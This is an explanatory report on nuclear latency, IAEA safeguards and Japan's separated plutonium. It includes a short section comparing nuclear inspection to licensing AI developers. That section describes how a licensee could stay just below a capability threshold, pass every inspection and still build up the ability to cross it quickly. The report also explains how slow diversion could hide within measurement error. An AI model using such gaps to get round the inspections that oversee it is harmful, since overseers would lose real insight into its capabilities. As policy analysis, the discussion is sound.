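# Nuclear Latency under Full Safeguards: Japan's Plutonium and the Licensing of AI Developers

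## Nuclear latency, safeguards and the licensing question

Japan owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, which a state can use to make nuclear bombs. It has not built a bomb and is not breaking any international rule on nuclear material.

Nuclear latency usually means that a state without nuclear weapons could build them fairly quickly because it already has the material, plants and skills. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) calls Japan arguably the most advanced latent state and counts 32 states that have at some time run a plant able to produce bomb material. Ten of those states went on to acquire nuclear weapons, and 17 of the other 22 had a weapons programme at some point.

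### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear weapon needs a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are fissile, which means their atoms split when a neutron hits them. Each split releases more neutrons, so a large enough lump can sustain the reaction. Neither material occurs naturally in usable form, so a state has to make it in large, specialised plants, and there are two ways to do this.

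The first is enrichment. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. An enrichment plant, which now usually uses centrifuges, raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapon designers want about 90%. The same kind of machine can produce both, so an operator who wants bomb material can keep enriching past reactor grade. Levite and Dalton (2026) write in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that peaceful reasons for enrichment become scarce at about 20%.

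The second is reprocessing. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, which is too radioactive to handle easily, until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. The owner can then blend it with uranium to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel for a reactor, or use it to make bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses a planning figure of 8 kg of plutonium per bomb. A plant that recycles fuel for power stations could therefore also supply an arsenal, whatever its owner intends.

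Getting fissile material takes up most of the time a state needs to build a bomb, according to the evidence that the political scientist Scott Sagan collected in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* in 2010. The oldest study he examined, from 1977, was by a team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who sorted the states without nuclear weapons by what they already had. The team estimated that the nine states with full access to fissile material, including Japan, would need one year to build a first bomb. The fifteen with a reactor but no means of getting plutonium out of the spent fuel would need four years, and all the others would need six or more. Every group would have to do the same work of shaping the metal, then designing, building and testing the device, so the extra years are the time needed to get the material.

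Sagan reasonably doubts these figures. Wohlstetter's team took its timings from American experience and assumed a competent government in a hurry. A later survey by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used the records of many countries. Of the 19 that had shown an interest in reprocessing, 13 produced more than a few grams, and reaching significant production took an average of ten years. For centrifuge enrichment, seven of 18 countries succeeded, and the average was 14 years. These averages combine rich and poor countries, and decades with very different export controls, so they are not a sound basis for forecasting a particular case. But the counts show that many governments wanted this technology and failed to get it working.

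Estimates that leave out fissile material can be badly wrong. In 2007 two political scientists, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, scored countries on seven indicators of nuclear capability, such as chemical engineers and electricity supply. Trinidad and Tobago, which had no uranium and no experience of running a research reactor, scored higher than North Korea for 2001. North Korea had already separated plutonium by then, and it tested a bomb five years later. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 countries had the know-how for nuclear weapons, but that they would also need the fissile material. Within a year Greenpeace had repeated the claim without that condition, saying that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb in several months.

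### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves open

The main international rules are in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Nearly every other state has joined and agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons undertakes not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in making them. Article III also requires the state to reach an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards, the accounting, inspections and monitoring by which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These safeguards cover all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, wherever it is. The same article requires inspectors to avoid hampering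 the country's economic and technological development, so the drafters were already worried that too much checking could do harm.

The treaty also contains concessions to its parties. Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as the state complies with Article II. Article X allows any party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must send the notice, with its reasons, to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it can leave even if they reject those reasons.

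Together, the four articles forbid the weapon but not the ability to make one. The treaty doesn't define "manufacture", as Levite and Dalton point out, and doesn't limit how much bomb-usable material a state may produce or store. A government can therefore acquire nearly everything it needs for a weapon while keeping to the letter of its commitments, a problem that Wohlstetter's team described in 1977 as "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it". The exact limit is unclear. Levite and Dalton suggest that a state which has made the fissile cores and the other weapon components has arguably gone too far, even if it never puts them together, but a state can do a great deal before reaching that point.

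According to Levite and Dalton, the treaty's negotiators knowingly permitted this because they wanted signatures. Governments still tempted by the bomb would renounce it only if, in extreme circumstances, they could leave on ninety days' notice and put their lawfully acquired plants and material to military use. A stricter treaty might have had far fewer members. Levite and Dalton think the bargain generally worked, since many states that had considered nuclear weapons later backed away even from keeping that option open. They are less sure about it now. One premise was that fissile material would stay difficult to make and even harder to make in secret, and the spread of centrifuges has weakened both assumptions.

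Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, argues in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024) that Article IV does not give every country a "right" to enrich uranium. He regards the claim that there is such a right as a political story promoted by Iran and its defenders, and thinks other governments made latency worse by going along with it. He has a point about the wording, because Article IV mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. But Article III expressly provides for trade in equipment for producing fissile material, as long as the material comes under safeguards, and it is hard to see why the drafters would have regulated a trade they thought illegitimate. Even if Ford is right that the treaty does not guarantee a right to enrichment or reprocessing plants, it does not ban them.

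The Carnegie study notes that the IAEA deals with nuclear material and related activities, and that no international body has a standing mandate to investigate warhead design or delivery systems. A finding that a state is in compliance can therefore be accurate without showing how soon the state could have a bomb, which is what its neighbours care about.

### Ability, intent and act

"Latency" and "hedging" are worth distinguishing because they call for different evidence and different responses, but people who write about this subject often use the terms interchangeably.

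Sagan defines nuclear latency as how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon from its current position if it chose to. He distinguishes this from self-sufficiency, or whether a state could eventually build a weapon without foreign help, which he thinks earlier researchers had been measuring by mistake. He also doubts that any single number can capture latency. Two states with identical plants may take quite different amounts of time, depending on how competent their institutions are, how badly their leaders want the weapon, and whether they would settle for one crude device or insist on warheads that fit a missile.

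Hedging requires intent, because the government keeps the weapons option on purpose, even though it does not use it for now. The standard reference is *Never Say Never Again*, an article from the early 2000s by Ariel Levite, who later co-wrote the Carnegie study. It describes hedging as a national strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and rolling back a weapons programme. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, borrows the phrase "latency with intent" from two other scholars and treats Iran as the clear case. Japan is harder to classify. Levite and Dalton find little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans for a weapons option, though they also note that it is reviewing its long-standing non-nuclear principles.

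(The vocabulary is not settled. Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capabilities that pile up unintentionally, as a by-product of a peaceful programme. Brewer and Sagan use it for capability whatever the motive. The wider sense is more practical, because it allows an observer to say how close a state is without first having to read its leaders' minds.)

A government's intentions are hard to judge, partly because it may keep them secret and partly because it may not have decided. Sagan takes up a suggestion by the scholar Itty Abraham that some programmes are better described as ambivalent than as ambiguous, because ministries and laboratories want different things and the leader wants to put off choosing. In such a case there is no hidden plan to discover, but a later government with firmer views would still inherit the plutonium.

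Breakout is the act of abandoning a commitment not to build a nuclear weapon and moving to build one. Breakout time runs from a state's decision to do this until it crosses the prohibited line. Warning time is the part of that period left after someone detects the violation, and only then can other governments respond. Analysts often use a shortcut and count only the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. This made sense for Iran, which had to enrich its uranium further, but it is of little use for a country that already owns tonnes of plutonium, because the remaining delay comes from all the other work needed to build a bomb.

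Open breakout is only one route to a bomb. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, distinguishes it from "sneak-out", in which a state makes its bomb material at a secret plant, and lists Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran as states that were caught trying this. North Korea later broke out openly. In "creep-out", a state gradually increases production at inspected plants until it can either break out or sneak out. Creep-out is the most awkward of the three for a rule-maker because each small increase may be lawful, even though inspectors can watch all of it happen.

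### The same question for AI developers

In 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", superintelligence being AI that far exceeds human ability. Such a body could license several developers, whether companies or state projects, to build advanced AI under common rules. Inspectors would visit them, and the licence would forbid them to exceed a set level of AI capability or amount of computing power used in training. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argued in the magazine Asterisk that computing power is the most likely counterpart to fissile material, because advanced AI needs so much of it and outsiders can locate and observe the data centres. He also acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. Nuclear inspectors know which activities are dangerous, but AI experts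 had not agreed on this when he wrote, and someone looking at a data centre could not easily tell whether its owner was using it for good or ill.

Even if governments solved those problems and the inspections worked, a licence that banned only crossing the threshold would have the same gap as the NPT. A licensed developer could train a model to just below the threshold and stop. It could then pass every inspection while buying more chips, hiring researchers and improving its methods. This would build up AI latency, the ability to cross the threshold quickly.

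It is mostly a technical question whether licensees could gather that much capability just below the line, and how long the last step would take them. The nuclear record offers clues about where to look but cannot settle it. Whoever writes the rules must decide whether the licence should allow it. They could accept latency, as the NPT's negotiators did, to get developers and governments to sign at all, or they could limit what a licensee may accumulate and risk having fewer of them inside the system.

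## How IAEA inspectors judge that a state is in compliance

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them against what its inspectors can measure and observe. In a guide to the system, the IAEA describes itself as an "objective international auditor" whose findings help dispel distrust between states.

These audits are based on a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists usually call INFCIRC/153. Its stated objective for safeguards is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful ...", along with deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion includes taking material for weapons or for "purposes unknown", so inspectors who find plutonium missing do not have to prove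 that anyone is building a bomb.

### How much plutonium, and how soon

The IAEA has set figures for both "significant" and "timely". The current edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For planning, the agency uses 8 kg of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in processing, so they differ from a critical mass, which is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

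Timeliness is based on conversion time, the time needed to turn material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. The Glossary gives seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide or fresh MOX fuel, and one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel. These are planning figures, not forecasts for Japan or any other state. They assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the non-nuclear parts of the bomb, and they exclude transport and final assembly.

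The physicist Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, set out the matching detection goals in a 2005 conference paper, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* According to Lyman, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of unirradiated plutonium within one month, and of plutonium in spent fuel within three. The one-month goal is already a compromise, because a fully prepared state that took plutonium oxide the day after an inspection could have the metal parts ready before the month was up.

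### From the state's declaration to the inspector's seal

The process begins with documents from the state. INFCIRC/153 requires each state to run a national system that records the amount and location of its nuclear material and every change in the amount. The state must also give the agency design information for each plant, and for a new plant this must happen before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors check the drawings against the building, because a pipe missing from the drawings could carry plutonium past their instruments.

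The agency uses the plant's design to divide it into material balance areas, where it is possible to measure all material that enters or leaves and to establish how much is inside when necessary. This is easy when the material comes as separate objects. In a power reactor, inspectors can count and identify the fuel assemblies, and the count should match the books exactly. It is much harder in reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants, which the agency calls bulk-handling facilities, because plutonium moves through them as liquid or powder. The operator has to weigh, sample and analyse the material to know how much there is.

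The operator takes a physical inventory, normally once a year, measuring all the material in the area. Inspectors then check the operator's list by weighing containers, measuring the radiation coming from them and sending some samples to a laboratory for chemical analysis. They can't test everything, so they choose items at random and use statistics to decide how many to test. The tests have to detect an empty container, a container with some of its contents missing and, hardest of all, many containers that are each missing a little.

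Between inventories, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a store's seal is intact and the recordings show no unexplained movement, inspectors can accept the earlier measurement without repeating it. They also make interim visits, some at short notice, because an annual check could not meet a one-month goal for detecting diversion.

Much of this routine guards against particular tricks. An operator could borrow plutonium from another plant for the duration of an inspection, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or overstate how much plutonium went into waste. The Glossary also describes a method that needs no false records, in which the operator removes some plutonium and lets the shortage appear in the accounts, hoping that inspectors will attribute it to measurement error.

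### The material balance

That method exploits the figure at the centre of the audit, material unaccounted for (MUF). Operators calculate it for each material balance area:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Receipts here include every recorded increase, and shipments every recorded decrease, including radioactive decay and waste. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the books, and the closing stock is the amount the operator measures. A positive MUF means some material appears to be missing, while a negative one means the operator has found more than expected. In a bulk-handling plant, MUF is almost never exactly zero, even if everybody is honest.

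*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, provides an example from 2025. Japan's reprocessing plants held 3,784 kg of separated plutonium at the start of the year. Decay and transfers to and from waste should have reduced this by about 0.6 kg, but the measured stock at the end of the year was a further 3.2 kg lower. This further difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF). At fuel fabrication, the measured stock was 0.5 kg higher than the recorded amount. (The Cabinet Office puts a minus sign in front of losses, the reverse of the IAEA's convention.) The Cabinet Office explains that such differences can come from measurement errors or from plutonium sticking to equipment.

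Both figures are well below 8 kg, but they are a weak test because Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and started none through fuel fabrication. They also give outsiders little detail. Hajime Matsukubo writes for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. Matsukubo points out in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of Dec. 31, 2024)* that the government used to publish accounts for each facility and process, but since its end-2022 release it has combined the holdings of the two organisations that run the plants. The public therefore cannot tell which plant the 3.2 kg belongs to.

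An earlier CNIC commentary, *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, raised two further objections. The first was that yearly gaps, each below a significant quantity, could add up to more than one. At 3.2 kg a year, that would take three years. The IAEA partly addresses this, since its analysts also add up the MUF over successive periods and look for trends. The second objection, which is harder to answer, was that the accounting gaps could be expected to grow with the quantity of plutonium separated. Japan's old reprocessing plant at Tokai separated only 259 kg in 2004, whereas its successor at Rokkasho was due to separate about 3.5 tonnes in its trial runs alone.

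Measurement error is largely a percentage of the amount measured. Random errors partly cancel out over many batches. But if the calibration of a tank is slightly off, every batch measured in it is wrong in the same direction, and the missing or surplus kilograms accumulate. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% in the material balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant, 0.5% for a plutonium fuel plant, 4% for separate stores of scrap, and 25% for waste.

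At full capacity, Rokkasho would handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An uncertainty of 1% on that amount is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Because this is a standard deviation, the plant would show a shortfall or surplus of more than 80 kg in about one year out of three, even if no plutonium had been diverted.

An inspectorate could not raise the alarm every time that happened. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in any one year, it must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg, which is 1.645 standard deviations. Stealing 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%, and a theft of 80 kg would go undetected about three times in four. Using the annual balance alone, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it were at least about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

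### Miller's criticism and the reply

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a calculation of this kind in 1990, when Japan was still planning Rokkasho. According to Lyman, Miller's threshold for the plant was 246 kg. Miller argued that the IAEA should judge its performance by its detection goals, and that it could not meet them at large plutonium plants. The agency had in effect conceded this by using a looser target, based on what instruments could then detect. It had dropped that target by 1991, which some people saw as a return to higher standards. Lyman suspects that dropping it also concealed how poor the measurements were.

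One remedy is to take inventory more often. If the 8-tonne plant drew up a balance every week, each one would cover about 154 kg, and 1% of that is only 1.5 kg. Miller found that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of a significant quantity. But Lyman notes that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including preparation, cleaning out the equipment and resolving anomalies, so weekly inventories would leave no time for production.

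Operators therefore use near-real-time accountancy. They estimate the plutonium in a running plant by measuring the contents of its tanks and calculating how much is in equipment they cannot measure directly, and they update the balance frequently. This method is best at detecting a sudden theft. An operator who removed 150 grams a week would have nearly 8 kg after a year, while each week's loss would be a tenth of the expected error. The losses might become visible over time, depending on how well the operator and the agency understood the persistent errors in their instruments.

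*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009), a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, is the fullest reply to Miller. Ehinger and Johnson, who wrote it and had worked on the problem, accept his central point that measurement alone could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity at a commercial-scale plant. They write that everyone involved had always recognised this. So the agency added other ways of checking that the plant was operating as its owner declared.

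At Tokai, an inspector worked each of three shifts whenever the plant was running, and more arrived for a monthly interim inventory. Rokkasho is about eight times as large, and the agency and its partners installed some 70 camera systems and more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems there. Radiation detectors in the unloading canals record spent fuel going in and the direction it moves, while underwater cameras show that the transport casks leave empty. Instruments track the solution from tank to tank, and the agency planned to check the material in process about every ten days. Before the operator permanently closed the radioactive cells, inspectors traced important pipes and helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks. They also recorded the layout with a laser scanner so they could look for later changes. Ehinger and Johnson still consider trained inspectors walking around the plant the most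 valuable resource.

The cameras and detectors are a good answer to the fear that someone could carry off dozens of bombs' worth of plutonium each year, because a thief would have to get past them as well as hide the loss in the accounts. But relying on them also changes the basis of the agency's claim. The agency can calculate the chance that a material balance will reveal a given loss, while its confidence in the whole system rests on a judgement about how well many separate checks work together.

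Lyman doubts that judgement for two reasons. The designers of the Rokkasho system said its success depended above all on open cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator, which the agency could not count on in a state that was trying to cheat. The agency also made compromises to save money, such as sharing an on-site laboratory. Ehinger and Johnson partly agree with him on the second point. They found it difficult and expensive to protect shared equipment against tampering, and recommend that each party have its own instruments wherever possible.

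His other evidence is an accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant whose operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. In 2005 the company discovered that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Its safeguards staff were the first to notice that something was wrong, but only eight months after the leak began. The liquid had collected inside the plant, so the accident is weak evidence about whether cameras and exit detectors would have caught a theft. But it suggests that accounting alone could miss a loss of more than 20 significant quantities for far longer than a month.

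### The discrepancies at Tokai

Japan has had two large accounting discrepancies, both at Tokai. One was at a plant that made MOX fuel, where plutonium powder stuck to the insides of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. The operator, the government-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), noticed the problem soon after the plant opened in 1988. It worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on a system to measure the residue without dismantling the equipment, but the measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Even if all of that was residue in the gloveboxes, a 15% error would be more than 10 kg, so the measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

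The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the plutonium properly, but PNC resisted. The Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington group that had published Miller's paper, made the dispute public in 1994. The group asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure, according to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*. Japanese officials insisted they knew where the material was. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," said a PNC spokesman quoted by WISE, an anti-nuclear information service.

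PNC then shut the plant, recovered the residue and replaced the equipment at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg. The recovery supports the official explanation. But it came more than two years after the discrepancy became public, and the agency's goal was to detect a diversion within a month. If some of the plutonium had really been missing, the inspectors would have found out much too late.

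The other discrepancy was at the Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003 officials said that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than they had estimated. Dawn, in *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003), described the shortfall as enough for 25 bombs and quoted an official who blamed mostly measurement problems and miscalculation. A few months later the government revised its account, saying that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg was in the metal cladding left over from the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into americium. That left 59 kg unexplained, or about seven significant quantities.

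The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF in the usual sense. It was the gap between the amount of plutonium expected in the spent fuel on arrival and the amount the plant measured. Reactor operators calculate the plutonium in spent fuel assemblies rather than weighing it, so some of the "missing" material may never have existed. Ehinger and Johnson blame both poor reactor calculations and poor control at the front end of the reprocessing plant. They report that studies of Tokai's records found a particular bias for each type of reactor, a pattern that points to calculation error more than to theft.

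Lyman questions how officials could have reached such exact revised figures when plutonium in waste is so hard to measure. His question is fair, and the 59 kg remained unexplained even by the government's own figures. But he presents the Tokai cases as accounting failures, not as evidence that Japan was secretly taking plutonium.

### Looking for what the state has not declared

Even good accounts cover only what a state has declared. In the early 1990s the IAEA discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states that had full safeguards agreements. Its inspectors had been concentrating on declared plants. The agency began reforms that led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can adopt alongside its main safeguards agreement.

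A state with an Additional Protocol must tell the agency about more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and trade in certain equipment, and let inspectors visit more places. Inspectors may wipe surfaces with very clean cloth and send the samples to a laboratory, where analysts can identify the material in particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. These traces can reveal work that the state did not declare. The Protocol also provides for sampling across wide areas, but the agency may not seek access for this until its Board of Governors has approved the method.

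In a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA's yearly finding covers the material the state has declared. The extra access under a Protocol allows the agency to draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To do so, its staff evaluate everything they know about the state, from inspection results to trade data. They must find no indications of diversion, of undeclared production or processing at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere else. For 2024, the IAEA reported that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had a Protocol, and that it had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 of them.

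Japan is in that group. The Cabinet Office says the IAEA presented the broader conclusion for 2025 to its Board in June 2026. A finding of "no indications" is weaker than proof that nothing happened, and its value depends on how much the inspectors could see. In Japan, they worked under both agreements and had decades of access to the main plants.

The IAEA has lacked such access in Iran. *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (Liechtenstein, 2026), an Associated Press article from the same month, described a confidential IAEA report on the country. Inspectors had been unable to visit the facilities affected by the war of June 2025, and the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. It declared itself "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" there. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can act if it finds that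 the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, even if nobody has shown that material was diverted.

A good record can also lead to lighter inspection. Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion, it may reduce routine checks at some plants, and Lyman notes that it may relax the one-month detection goal. The reasoning is that stolen plutonium is of little use without a place to make it into weapon parts, and the agency has found no sign of a secret plant. Lyman thinks this puts too much trust in the agency's ability to find one. He would rather it improved the accounts at the plants it already knows about.

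### What the inspectors do not judge

The broader conclusion depends on what a state did with its material, not how much it has. If Japan doubled its plutonium stock of about 44 tonnes and declared all of it, inspectors would have more to check but could still reach the same conclusion. Quantity is mainly a practical problem for them, because the more plutonium a plant processes, the less they can prove from its accounts.

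Inspectors do not ask whether the state needs the plutonium. A Carnegie Endowment study calls Japan's compliance with safeguards exemplary, but also describes concerns going back to the 1980s that the country would separate more plutonium than it could use. Both can be true because neither INFCIRC/153 nor the NPT limits how much plutonium a state may hold. INFCIRC/153 also requires the agency to avoid undue interference in peaceful nuclear activities and to request only the information it needs.

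The agency deliberately does not assess a state's intentions. When planning inspections, its staff map the technically plausible routes by which the state could acquire one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. The Glossary specifies that this analysis involves no judgement about whether the government intends to follow any of them. Inspectors would find it hard to keep governments' cooperation if they judged their motives, but leaving motives out means that a state with a firm plan to keep the weapons option open can receive the same finding as a state with no such plan.

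The finding also includes no estimate of how quickly a state could switch to making nuclear weapons. The latest finding on Japan covers 2025 and reached the Board around the middle of 2026. The safeguards agreement would end if the state left the NPT, even if inspectors had found nothing wrong.

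## Japan's plutonium: amounts, locations and reasons

Most of Japan's separated plutonium is still in Britain and France, where companies extracted it from Japanese spent fuel under contract. The table gives Japan's holdings at the end of 2025, from the Cabinet Office's annual report of August 2026. The last column shows each amount divided by 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity.

| Location | Separated plutonium (kg) | Significant quantities (approx.) |
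|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants in Japan | 3,781 | 470 |
| Fuel fabrication plant in Japan | 3,907 | 490 |
| Reactors and research sites in Japan | 2,224 | 280 |
| Total in Japan | 9,911 | 1,240 |
| Britain | 21,693 | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |
| Total abroad | 34,481 | 4,310 |
| All holdings | 44,392 | 5,550 |

(The three domestic amounts add up to one kilogram too many because of rounding.)

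The figure of 5,550 is not a count of the bombs Japan could make. The 8 kg is a planning figure, and a bomb might need more or less depending on the designer's skill. Nearly four fifths of the stock is in two nuclear-armed states, which are unlikely to return it for a weapons programme. Most of the plutonium in Japan is in MOX powder or finished fuel, so making metal for a bomb would first require separating it chemically from the uranium. Even so, a first arsenal would need only a small fraction of the 1,240 significant quantities in Japan, and this would hold even if the conversion were wrong by a factor of ten.

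Nine countries report their civilian plutonium to the IAEA under common guidelines. At the end of 2024 Britain had 140.9 tonnes on its soil, France 113.7, Russia 66.1 and the United States 49.4, while China had not reported. The British and French totals include Japanese plutonium stored there. Japan had 8.6 tonnes at home. The other three countries, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, had almost none, so Japan is the only one of the nine without nuclear weapons that keeps tonnes of separated plutonium.

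Another 201 tonnes of plutonium, approximately, is still in Japan's spent fuel, with about 175 tonnes at reactor sites and 27 at reprocessing plants. The amount grew by about 10 tonnes in 2025. This plutonium is the raw material for the plant at Rokkasho, but Japan cannot easily extract it at present because it has no reprocessing plant in operation.

The separated stock hardly changed in 2025. Nobody separated new plutonium for Japan, and no Japanese reactor irradiated any of the existing stock. In November a ship brought 32 MOX fuel assemblies from France for Kansai Electric Power's Takahama power station. They contained 1,283 kg of plutonium, with about 40 kg, or five significant quantities, in each assembly. The shipment raised the stock in Japan from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes and reduced the stock in France by about the same amount.

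These statistics count plutonium as used, and remove it from the separated stock, once a reactor starts to irradiate the MOX assembly that contains it. Much of the plutonium will still be in the fuel when it is unloaded, but extracting it would require reprocessing again.

### How the stock built up

Japan's planners wanted plutonium because they expected to run short of uranium. *Nuclear Security Deficiency*, a history of Japanese fuel policy published by the Nautilus Institute, traces the policy to the 1950s. It quotes a speaker who explained the policy by saying that a country with so few resources ought to get as much as possible out of uranium, and who connected this with Japan's reasons for going to war in the Pacific.

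An ordinary power reactor gets most of its energy from the scarce uranium-235. A fast reactor, which runs on faster neutrons, is much better at turning the plentiful uranium-238 into plutonium that it can burn. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy 2025* (2026) explains that a fast reactor can be designed to produce more fissile material than it consumes. Such a reactor is called a breeder, and a country with a fleet of them would need to import very little uranium. But the first breeders need plutonium to start, so Japan had to separate plutonium before it had the reactors to use it.

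The plant at Tokai began reprocessing spent fuel in 1977, but it was small, so Japan's utilities also signed reprocessing contracts with companies in Britain and France. Most of the plutonium Japan now owns came from the work done under those contracts.

Japan never built a commercial breeder reactor. Monju, the prototype in Fukui prefecture, first sustained a chain reaction in 1994. In December 1995 its liquid sodium coolant leaked and caught fire, and PNC, the state corporation that ran it, hid video footage of the damage. Operators restarted Monju in May 2010, but that August a heavy piece of refuelling machinery fell into the reactor vessel, and the reactor never ran again. The government gave up on Monju in 2016 but still wants a fast reactor. Its current roadmap has a demonstration plant starting up by 2050.

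That left ordinary reactors, which can run partly on MOX fuel. In 2009 the utilities aimed to have 16 to 18 reactors using it by 2015. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's reactors shut down one after another, and for almost two years from September 2013 none was running. By March 2026, according to the white paper, 15 were operational, of which four can use MOX.

The utilities have repeatedly overestimated how much plutonium they would use. According to *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, they used about 1.2 tonnes between mid-2018 and the end of 2021, or roughly 0.35 tonnes a year. At that rate the present stock would last more than 120 years. In February 2022 they planned to use 1.0 tonne in fiscal 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026) and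 2.1 tonnes in fiscal 2026. They used none in fiscal 2025 and now plan to use 0.7 tonnes in fiscal 2026.

Japan's largest plutonium holding is in Britain, where nobody can make it into fuel. Britain closed its MOX plant in 2011, after Fukushima had removed the Japanese demand the plant depended on. The holding fell by only 20 kg in 2025.

### Rokkasho and the plans for using plutonium

Japan is nevertheless trying to finish a plant that would separate much more. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), whose main shareholders are the utilities, began building the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 1993 and meant to complete it in 1997. It has since postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). Test operations started in 2006 and produced most of the plutonium now at Japan's reprocessing plants, but trouble with the furnace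 that seals liquid waste in glass stopped them for about three and a half years. After Fukushima the new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) imposed stricter safety rules. It approved the plant's basic design in 2020 and has been reviewing the details ever since. (The same rules finished off Tokai. As Nuclear Engineering International reported, its operator decided in 2014 to scrap that plant because it would be too hard to bring up to standard.)

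The latest deadline for Rokkasho is the end of March 2027, and JNFL will probably miss it. Kansai Electric Power said in its 12 June report to Fukui prefecture (2026) that JNFL had finished explaining the design to the regulator and would need three to four months to prepare an amended application. JNFL had intended to reach that point the previous November. The utility still listed the completion target as unchanged, but three weeks later an official from the national energy agency told the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where Rokkasho stands, that it might slip. The governor, Soichiro Miyashita, asked for a new schedule that JNFL could keep, the Saitama Shimbun (2026) reported. At a meeting on 7 September 2026, Nuclear Regulation Authority staff told JNFL to continue preparing the amended application and to do more work on its inspection plans, according to the authority's record.

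Production would begin some time after the plant is completed. Under JNFL's operating plan of January 2026, summarised in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would process its first 70 tonnes of spent fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027. By fiscal 2030 it would process 400 tonnes a year and recover 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. Gensuikin's keynote report (2026), from a Japanese anti-nuclear campaign, cites an official calculation that the plant would yield about 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at its full capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Safeguards analysts have used a round figure of 8 tonnes.

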